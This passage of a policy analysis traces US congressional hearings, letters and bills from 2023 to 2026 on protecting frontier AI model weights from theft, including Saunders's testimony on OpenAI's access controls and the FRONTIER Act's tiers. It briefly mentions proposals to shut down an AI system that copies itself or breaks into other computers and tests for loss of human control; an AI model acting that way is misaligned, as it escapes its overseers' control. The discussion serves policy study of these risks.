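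Hawley's interest in chips was still reasonable. Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, wanted senators to remember above all that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. By then Anthropic was emphasizing chips as Hawley had, though it wanted to keep them out of China and he had feared losing the supply from Taiwan. Chip controls also have some effect on theft, because they make a stolen model harder to run at scale.

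### Bengio and Russell on access

Neither of the other witnesses mentioned model theft in writing, but both discussed who should have access to powerful models. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, listed access first among four things governments could influence. He wanted the most capable AI to be treated like passenger jets and security clearances, which the authorities restrict to very few people, selected for skill and trustworthiness. Once a trained model exceeded a certain level of competence, only licensed people and organisations would have access to it or its source code, and someone would keep track of who worked with advanced systems.

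Bengio was probably thinking mainly of open release. When Blumenthal asked how to address the misuse of models whose weights were already public, Bengio suggested that the government stop companies from releasing more of the large ones. A licensing system would also offer some protection against insiders, since a developer would have to vet engineers before giving them access to the weights. It would do much less against hackers, who would try to take the weights without a licence. To address hacking, a regulator would have to attach security conditions to the developer's own licence, as Altman had suggested. Bengio wanted an international treaty and a UN agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to standardise "cybersecurity countermeasures" for AI, but he didn't say what those should be.

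Bengio's call for "highly secure and decentralized laboratories" referred to new laboratories that would work on defences against dangerous AI, not to existing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratories would be in several countries and under joint oversight, and would ideally be non-profit and independent of governments. In the hearing he suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries. He thought the laboratories should keep some of the research classified and share it only with trusted parties.

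Bengio wanted several countries involved in case one of them stopped being democratic while it controlled a superhuman AI. This would make the programme harder for any one government to misuse, but it would probably also give thieves more places to attack, a drawback Bengio did not discuss. If the laboratories held dangerous models of their own, the least secure one could put the work of all the others at risk.

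Russell doubted that anyone could control a model once it had spread. He wrote that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible", and he looked for a solution in hardware because only a few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips. Today's computers run any program unless they detect that it is malicious. Russell wanted machines that would run only programs shown to be safe. At first, a machine could check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Eventually, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the hardware could verify quickly. He admitted that the change would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

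The signature check Russell proposed would do little to stop someone from using stolen weights. A signature shows who produced a file and that nobody has altered it, so an exact copy of an approved model would pass. The check might still block a copy that a thief had retrained to remove its safeguards. To stop a thief from running an exact copy, the machine would also have to check who had permission to run it, which Russell did not propose. A state with its own chip industry could avoid the checks, although Russell told senators that developing separate hardware would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

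Russell also proposed requiring developers to be able to reliably terminate a system and any copies it had made of itself, and to do so if the system began to replicate or broke into other computers. He was concerned with a model that escapes without human help, so this requirement would not have helped with theft either.

Later in the hearing, Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Russell named Britain first. He had visited China's main AI institutions a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China. He described most Chinese systems as copies that were not nearly as good as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He had sat on a panel for an event honouring China's top 50 AI start-ups, and thought state security was the main customer of about 40 of them. They were very good at recognising faces and voices but weaker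 in areas like reasoning and planning. But he added that China had declared its intention to lead the world and was probably investing more public money than the United States.

Russell's assessment could support either side of an argument about how much theft matters. If Chinese developers were well behind, losing a few secrets might matter less in the short run. But a country that can only build inferior copies has more to gain from stealing the original, and Russell thought the Chinese government was ambitious. Blumenthal did not ask him about Chinese espionage, and Russell did not bring it up.

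### How the senators followed up

Blumenthal wanted the hearing to produce "real laws, enforceable laws". He had dismissed the White House commitments, which included a promise to protect unreleased weights, as unspecific and unenforceable. His list of likely rules covered licences for high-risk development, independent testing, limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and more openness about how models work. He did not suggest making the promise about weights a legal duty, though a licensing law could have included one.

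Blumenthal also asked about a duty to report serious incidents, similar to the reporting of accidents to the aviation regulator. All three witnesses supported it, and Amodei did not think it would hold back innovation. Nobody asked whether a company would have to report the theft of a model. Blumenthal talked about failures and unsafe products, and a law written along those lines might well have missed theft, because a stolen model keeps working normally for its owner and the public may see no harm for months.

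Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Russell wanted a regulatory agency, and rules to remove AI systems from the market if they behaved in certain unacceptable ways. Bengio wanted spending on safety to match spending on making AI more capable, and mentioned hardware, cybersecurity and national security as areas to fund. Amodei chose testing and auditing. He urged Congress to act fast because he expected the biological danger to arrive in 2025 or 2026, with some chance that it would come in 2024.

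None of them named the security of model weights. Bengio came closest when he mentioned "cybersecurity", but he meant investment to protect the public. Amodei had put the supply chain first in his written testimony, but when he had to choose, he named testing. He may have thought testing would cover more kinds of risk, and he described it as a structure Congress could build on to address many other concerns. Even so, senators would have concluded that testing mattered most to Anthropic.

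The subcommittee kept its record open for two weeks so that senators could send written questions. The contents of the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record list none, though its record of the May hearing lists several sets of questions and answers. There is no public sign that any senator asked Amodei which standards he had in mind or what they would cost.

The publicity afterwards was mostly about subjects other than weight theft. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) highlighted Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the movement of jobs overseas. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* opened with election security. Journalists focused on the more frightening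 part of Amodei's argument, as in Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

The subcommittee held another hearing on AI on 12 September. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I.* lists the witnesses as the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In April 2026, when the Judiciary Committee heard testimony on threats to American AI, Toner began with distillation.

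## Insider accounts of security at OpenAI and the Senate's response

In the 2023 hearings, senators heard about security at AI companies mainly from the companies' own executives. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public. That September a former OpenAI researcher testified under oath that there had been times when hundreds of the company's engineers could have stolen its best models.

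### The 2023 intrusion

The Times report, which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the incident. They said the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker reportedly did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the theft was of know-how rather than model weights.

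OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement. The two sources said the executives saw no reason for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought national security was not at risk, since they took the hacker to be a private person who, as far as they knew, had no ties to a foreign government.

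The first reason makes sense if the purpose of disclosure is to warn people whose data a thief has taken, but it leaves out what a rival could do with OpenAI's research. The second reason is weaker because the FBI is usually better placed than a victim to identify a hacker, and a private individual can sell stolen secrets to a government.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed work at OpenAI on the safety of future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for leaking other information, and he called the firing politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. OpenAI's head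 of security, Matt Knight, said the company had started investing in security years before it launched ChatGPT.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else obtained it. But she was talking about existing technology, and design secrets like those the hacker took from OpenAI could also help a rival build more capable models later.

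### Warner's letters of 2023

In April 2023, the same month that OpenAI's executives told their staff about the hacker, Senate Intelligence Committee chairman Mark Warner asked the company about past security incidents. He did so in a letter dated 26 April to the chief executives of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023) reproduces the letter, in which he urged the companies to put security "at the forefront" of their work and wrote that some regulation was necessary.

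Warner used "security" broadly. He singled out training data of doubtful origin, attackers who tamper with that data, and inputs designed to make a model go wrong. He did not mention model theft or the LLaMA leak of the previous month.

Some of Warner's 16 questions were still relevant to theft. He asked how the companies prevented unauthorised access to their systems and models, how they monitored for breaches, and which security standards they followed. In question 11 he asked how each company had handled past incidents. He wanted replies by 26 May. A full answer from OpenAI would have covered the intrusion, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

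Warner (2023) told President Biden in July that leading AI companies, which he did not name, had confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity, including suspected intrusions into their own networks. That could explain such silence. He said the FBI and other agencies already had people and procedures for handling these reports, but he thought the government had not done enough to reach the AI industry. His committee had advanced a provision directing the president to write a strategy for working with AI companies on security risks. The provision might have made reporting easier, but it would not have required OpenAI to report anything.

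The following month Warner thanked the seven companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House. He thought they had agreed to much of what he had sought in April, but he wanted them to extend the commitments to less capable models (Warner, 2023). He added that responsibility ultimately lay with Congress. He has since become more explicit about theft, and a bill his office posted in July 2026 includes "model theft or extraction attacks" in its definition of an AI security vulnerability (U.S. Senate, 2026).

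### The senators' 2024 letter to OpenAI

On 22 July 2024, less than three weeks after the Times report, five senators wrote to Sam Altman. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led the group, which also included Warner, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Angus King. Their letter contained twelve questions, with answers due by 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

In question 5, the senators asked what "security and cybersecurity protocols" OpenAI had or planned to stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from "stealing an AI model, research, or intellectual property". This was much more direct than anything in the LLaMA letter or Warner's 2023 letters. Because the question mentioned research as well as models, it covered the earlier intrusion as well as the theft of weights, which had not happened. The senators cited the Times article in a footnote, so Warner may have learned about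 the intrusion from the newspaper.

The question was weak because OpenAI could answer it with a list of policies. The senators did not ask whether outside experts had tested the protocols or whether anyone had ever got past them. A detailed public answer would have helped attackers, but the senators could have asked for a private briefing.

Two other questions were about security. The senators asked in question 4a whether employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's cybersecurity practices. They asked in question 12 for documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet its White House commitments, which included protecting unreleased weights. Most of the remaining questions were about safety research, outside testing and the treatment of employees who criticised the company.

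Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he said that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years. He also said that it would not enforce agreements that barred current and former employees from criticising it, unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Kwon also cited a new safety and security committee. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) adds that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of its GPT-4o model.

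These news accounts mention no specific protection against theft. They also don't mention an answer to question 4a, although OpenAI had acknowledged Aschenbrenner's concerns to the Times earlier that month.

Other members of Congress then focused on whether employees could speak out. On 1 August Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI about its restrictive agreements. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports had been made since March to an anonymous "Integrity Line" that Kwon had described in his reply, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used the line (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The answers might have revealed complaints about security, but they would not have shown how well OpenAI protected its models.

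### Saunders's testimony

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing with former insiders on 17 September 2024, and all four witnesses testified under oath. One witness, William Saunders, had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could understand and control AI systems before resigning that February.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders warned that AI as capable as people at most work would be a valuable target for thieves, including foreign adversaries. He wrote that OpenAI claimed to take security seriously but that "internal security was not prioritized". He said that for long periods, weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

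If hundreds of people could reach the weights, as Saunders described, an outsider who took over any one of their accounts might have been able to reach them too. RAND's security levels address insider threats only at SL3 and above, so if Saunders was right, OpenAI probably fell short of SL3 during those periods.

Saunders blamed OpenAI's priorities. When Blumenthal asked whether the company rewarded safety work, Saunders said that one of its goals was "maintaining research velocity". According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that would give researchers extra work or slow them down. This plausibly explains how a fast-growing company could leave known weaknesses open, since researchers would feel the inconvenience every day while a theft might never happen.

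Later, Blumenthal asked whether regulation would put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Saunders replied that a foreign government might steal an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, leaving each country afraid of how the other would use it. He did not think a country could keep a lead "without being really careful about security". His reply gave senators a reason to think that a security rule could make it harder for China to catch up, although companies often argue that rules would help it do so.

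His statement is the strongest public evidence from this period about how a leading developer protected its weights. He had first-hand knowledge, named a specific model and could have faced prosecution for lying. But nobody else at the hearing confirmed the weaknesses he described, and he provided no documents or dates. He did not claim that anyone had used the weaknesses to steal a model. He worked in research, so he may not have known about alarms that would have caught someone copying the weights. He had left seven months earlier, so he could not show that the weaknesses still existed.

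Other former employees supported parts of Saunders's account. Aschenbrenner had complained to the board about weak protection against foreign theft. Blumenthal read out a statement by Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager, who had left for Anthropic. Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models, including on security. Neither confirmed that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4. All three had worked on safety and fallen out with OpenAI's leaders over its priorities, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

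OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied what Saunders said about access controls. The Decoder reported that OpenAI announced that week that Zico Kolter would lead its safety and security committee, with broad powers to monitor safety measures during model development and release. The announcement did not address the complaint about who could copy the weights. Saunders had predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, and he doubted it would be ready in time.

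The senators do not seem to have asked Saunders what the weaknesses were, how long they lasted or whether OpenAI had fixed them. There is also no public sign that Blumenthal and Hawley, who agreed on much of this subject, sought OpenAI's internal records.

### The other witnesses

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, recommended independent audits so that lawmakers would not have to rely on companies' own descriptions of their work (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner, 2024). Her written statement did not mention model theft, but audits would suit security particularly well because a company could show confidential information to a vetted auditor without publishing it, and the auditor could have checked a claim like Saunders's.

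Toner also wanted Congress to write the reporting requirements for advanced AI into law. Under President Biden's executive order, developers had to tell the government, among other things, how they protected their weights. A law could have preserved that duty when President Trump revoked the order four months after Toner's recommendation.

David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, focused on models that developers publish. He warned senators that once a company releases a model's weights, "you never get them back", and he opposed any exemption for such models. He also saw very little clear progress on the White House commitments. In his experience, lobbyists persuaded California legislators to make requirements optional by replacing "shall" with "may".

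Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, suggested that government staff could inspect companies from the inside while promising to protect their trade secrets. She also described an intermediate option for sharing models, in which her employer, Hugging Face, could require people to identify themselves or complete training before downloading one. Meta had vetted LLaMA applicants in a similar way, but this had not stopped the weights from spreading.

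All four supported some form of independent scrutiny or binding rules, and three of them spoke about protecting whistleblowers. Saunders told senators that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticise it, and that those who refused to sign would lose their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

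Toner explained that whistleblower protections generally cover people who report illegal conduct, but few laws applied to AI development, so an employee who reported a dangerous but legal practice might not be protected. Poor security for model weights was one such practice. Saunders wanted protection for people who reported serious risks as well as crimes, and a government contact who understood the subject.

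### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* to protect such employees. The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any security failure that could let a person, including a foreign entity, acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". An employee could report such a failure without showing that the company had broken a law or that anyone had stolen anything. Saunders's complaint about access controls would almost certainly have qualified.

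The bill also covers violations of federal law and, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who warned Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. The bill would probably not have protected the Times's two sources, because those channels do not include the press. They also do not include the specialist contact Saunders had requested.

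The bill also would not require a company to fix the weakness. Its effect on security would be indirect. If any engineer could safely tell a senator about a flaw, executives might take more care, and Congress would have better information for writing a security law.

The bill had support from both parties. Grassley's original co-sponsors were the Republicans Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and the Democrats Schatz, Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons. Schatz had led the 2024 letter to OpenAI, and Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar had all questioned the former insiders. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House version on the same day, and AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed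 the bill in a statement from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025).

That support has not moved the bill forward. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and nothing further had happened by mid-June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. California has enacted some whistleblower protections, but Winshell found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards. The federal bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

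## Bipartisan Senate frameworks for frontier developers

The whistleblower bill would protect an engineer who reported weak security, but it would not require the company to fix the problem. Two groups of senators had already outlined laws to regulate frontier developers directly. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their outline in September 2023. Mitt Romney and three colleagues published theirs in April 2024 and turned it into a bill that December. Only the Romney group's proposal would have explicitly required developers to protect their model weights.

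### Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan

Blumenthal and Hawley released their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act six weeks after Amodei asked their subcommittee for strict security standards. It was a short list of principles with no statutory text. Georgetown's CSET divides it into five parts: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal liability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

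Licensing was the most ambitious part. Companies would have needed a government licence to work on language models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). To get one, they would have had to test their models for potential harm before deployment and disclose what went wrong after launch. They would also have had to manage risks and submit to audits, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

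The national security part of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework came closest to addressing model theft. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), the senators wanted the government to use sanctions, export controls and similar laws to keep American technology, including advanced AI models and chips, away from hostile countries. These restrictions would have stopped an American developer from selling its weights to a Chinese company, but not a hacker working for that company from stealing them.

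None of the five parts required developers to secure their model weights. The omission may not mean much in such a short document, since an oversight body could have required licence holders to manage the risk of theft. But the senators were mostly concerned with harm to the public, and a company could have planned thoroughly for that without addressing who could copy the weights. The senators had also heard a specific request for security standards in July and did not include it.

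Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. He and Hawley do not appear to have turned the whole outline into a bill. Two years later, they proposed a testing programme instead.

### The framework of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent a second outline to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls it the first congressional framework to deal only with the extreme risks of future models.

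The senators named four such risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They left out most of Blumenthal and Hawley's concerns, such as privacy and child protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears advanced AI could threaten human survival, was "heartened" by the proposal. Its *Romney Framework comments* (2024) described the framework as one of the first in Congress to directly address extreme risks.

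The rules would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), the same threshold President Biden's executive order had used. The model also had to be general-purpose or intended for work in a dangerous field such as bioengineering or nuclear development.

The senators proposed duties at three stages. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have had to check who their customers were and report large purchases. Developers would have had to notify an overseer before training a model and build in safeguards against the four risks. They would also have needed a licence before releasing it. The licence could have allowed open publication of a low-risk model but limited a riskier one to vetted customers.

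While building a model, developers would have had to meet cybersecurity standards intended to keep its weights from being stolen or leaked early, and the overseer could have required reports on how they did so. This timing was sensible because an unreleased model can be a more valuable target than one already on sale.

The senators did not decide what the standards should contain or how strong an attacker the standards should keep out. RAND did not publish its five security levels until the following month, so the senators had no widely known scale to cite.

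The senators also left Congress to choose whether the overseer would be a committee of several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* notes that the overseer would have to involve experts whichever option Congress chose. The choice mattered for security because the Energy Department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, while Commerce deals with technology companies and runs most export controls.

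### The December 2024 bill

The four senators answered several of these questions on 19 December, when they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. They chose the Commerce Department, which would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office headed by a new under secretary. They kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but added that a model must be "accessible to users in the United States".

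The senators dropped the April framework's licence, so the government would have had to object to a release rather than give permission first. A developer would have run a government-designed test, sent the results to the office and given notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The office could then have started a review of up to 90 days and banned the model if the developer had not sufficiently reduced one of the listed risks.

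For security, the bill set out a chain of duties:

1. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian networks, would develop or choose standards to "safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information". It would work with the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and the new office.
2. Developers would have to implement those standards.
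3. They would report to the office on how they had done so.
4. The office could set up ways to verify the reports.
5. A developer that failed to comply would face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The phrase "other sensitive information" could have included the research discussions that a hacker took from OpenAI in 2023, which a rule about weights alone would not have covered.

The bill also allowed prison sentences of up to ten years, but only for knowingly deploying a model that the office had banned, not for ignoring the security standards. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that later endorsed the whistleblower bill, welcomed the measure. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie specifically mentioned its provisions against cyberattacks by foreign adversaries.

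### What Larch would have had to do

Suppose Larch, the imaginary company with a two-terabyte weights file, used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its $100 million model. Suppose also that hundreds of its engineers can copy the file, as Saunders said hundreds at OpenAI could.

| Text | What Larch would have had to do about its weights | Who would have checked |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 framework | Nothing specific, beyond a general duty to manage risks | An independent oversight body, through audits |
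| April 2024 framework | Meet cybersecurity standards against leaks and theft | An overseer of Congress's choosing |
| December 2024 bill | Meet standards led by CISA and report on them | A Commerce Department office, which could decide whether to verify the reports |

Under Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, Larch could have passed its audits while all those engineers kept their access. The auditors would have looked mainly at whether Larch tested its model and reported problems. An engineer who took the weights to a foreign company would have broken the law, but Larch would probably not have breached its licence.

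The April framework would have required some action from Larch, but how much depended on the standard the overseer adopted. Under something like RAND's SL2, Larch would have had to keep the weights on its servers and bring in outside security reviewers. It could have left its engineers' access mostly unchanged, because RAND's measures against insiders begin at SL3.

The same uncertainty applied to the December bill, although the NSA's role made it more likely that the standards would seriously address the threat from foreign intelligence services. If the standards had required Larch to make its engineers work through restricted software, and Larch had finished 90 days late, the fines could have reached $90 million, almost as much as Larch spent on training. A company of that size would have had a strong reason to finish on time, but one that spends billions a year might have found it cheaper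 to pay the fines for a while than to slow its research.

However, Larch's duty to meet the security standards would not have begun until CISA wrote them, which might have taken a long time. The bill gave Commerce one year to issue its standards for safety testing but set no deadline for CISA.

The condition about American users left another gap. Larch's lawyers could have argued that the security rules did not cover its newest model between the end of training and release, because users could not yet access it. The senators probably did not intend this, because they defined a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a training run.

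Larch also might not have had to tell the government if someone stole the weights. The bill would have required it to report on how it implemented the standards, but not to report breaches, although the standards might have added that duty. The office could not have banned Larch's model just because the company stored it carelessly, since the office's power to ban depended on the dangers of the model itself. Its reviewers would still have had to check that Larch was complying with the rest of the law.

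### The arguments over licensing

Supporters of licensing argued that developers could not predict what their next model would be able to do, so they should be required to manage the risk. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured regulation, made this argument in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, citing models that could help someone carry out targeted phishing or cause a pandemic. But it wanted a bill to include specific criteria that the 2023 framework lacked. CSET also thought Congress needed to define the main elements of a licence before anyone could issue one.

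A common objection to licences is that they favour large companies, because start-ups have fewer lawyers and testers and less time for compliance. This suspicion was natural given that OpenAI, which already had a leading model on the market, supported licensing in 2023. Hawley's support for licensing is a little surprising, since he worried about a few corporations controlling AI.

The Romney group answered that its rules would apply only to the largest and most advanced models. The senators' December bill also stated that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but this expressed the opinion of Congress and would not have exempted start-ups. The compute threshold was the better answer, because a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford a security team.

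But the senators weakened this answer by defining a developer to include anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, and it can cost very little. Read literally, the bill would have applied to a ten-person start-up that adapted a large open-weight model to answer legal questions. The start-up would have had to follow federal standards for guarding weights nearly identical to a file anyone could download.

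A second objection is that a threshold based on computing goes out of date. Amodei estimated in 2023 that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations using a quarter of the computing. The later model would be just as useful to a thief, but its developer would have no duty to protect it. Chips also get faster and cheaper, so the threshold may come to cover companies whose models are no longer especially dangerous.

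The senators tried to address this by having the Commerce Secretary review the definition at least every two years. The Secretary would have based the review on what models could do in the dangerous fields, which is closer to the concern than a count of operations. But the Secretary could only recommend changes, and adopting them would have required another law. Congress had rarely passed laws on AI, so the original threshold might have stayed in place for a long time.

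Others doubted that the government needed a new regulator when NIST, CISA and the NSA already employed people who understood AI or security. The December bill partly addressed this objection. It would have placed the new office in an existing department, and eight federal bodies would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. CISA, rather than the new office, would have led the work on security standards. The bill authorised $50 million for the office but no separate money for CISA, which suggests the senators thought CISA could do this work with its existing resources.

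These objections apply mainly to licensing and pre-release testing. Congress could require developers to protect their weights without making anyone ask permission to release a model, as the Romney group eventually proposed. However, a regulator that can only impose fines has to wait for a company to break a rule, whereas one that issues licences can withhold a licence until the company fixes its security.

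The senators introduced the bill fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, and the Commerce Committee did not act on it. Romney retired from the Senate in January 2025. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists the bill as defunct.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme at the Energy Department instead of the licensing body the senators had proposed earlier. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before deploying those models. Testers would look for dangers including loss of human control and a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon.

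The bill would let the Energy Secretary require developers to hand over material for testing, which could include model weights, but it would not set a standard for how developers protect those weights. The department would then have to protect copies of the country's most advanced models. It has more experience of keeping secrets than most AI companies do, but storing a copy on a second network still adds some risk by giving thieves another place to look. The senators did not require the transfer in every case, so testers could instead examine a model in the developer's own building.

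Even after Saunders's testimony about weak access controls, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which has not become law, proposed measuring what a foreign adversary could do with a model without requiring developers to make the model harder to steal. In that respect it was a step back from the Romney group's bill, which had died nine months earlier.

### Weight security in the 2026 bills

The House took the lead in 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had introduced the House whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Members publish discussion drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill. This one ran to 269 pages, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and its main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

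Obernolte and Trahan included weight security in their draft. Each large developer would have to publish a framework for managing its risks. Roll Call reports that the framework would have to explain how the developer handled "the cybersecurity of nonpublic model weights". A licensed outside organisation would check compliance twice a year, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, adds that the draft called for studies of the security of weights and data centres.

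The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One dispute was over a three-year freeze on state AI laws. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

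Three weeks later Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower AI Incident Reporting Act. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about security breaches, dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. A theft of weights would presumably count as a breach that developers must report, but the bill would give them no new duty to prevent theft.

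On 23 July Obernolte introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, with Trahan among its five original co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed security duties of these measures. A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Because this duty applies only to "nonpublic" weights, a company could still publish its weights, as it could under the White House commitments.

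A company could satisfy a rule like that with a weak plan if it alone decided what the plan contained. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations within 180 days setting minimum requirements for every part of the framework. Those regulations would largely determine how well developers had to protect their weights. Compared with the Romney bill, the act would give developers more freedom to choose their methods and the government a firm deadline for setting the minimum requirements.

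The duties depend on the size of the developer:

| Developer | Spending on AI development in the past 36 months | Revenue in the same period | Main duties on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report a theft |
| Large frontier | At least $1 billion | Over $50 million | Also publish and follow a security plan, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier | At least $10 billion | Over $5 billion | Also have a licensed organisation judge whether the plan is good enough, at least every six months |

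Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defended this approach in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The tiers answer the objection about incumbents better than the Romney group did. Counting spending as well as revenue also makes sense, because a developer with billions in investment and few customers may have weights well worth stealing. The June draft would have exempted such a company from its main duties.

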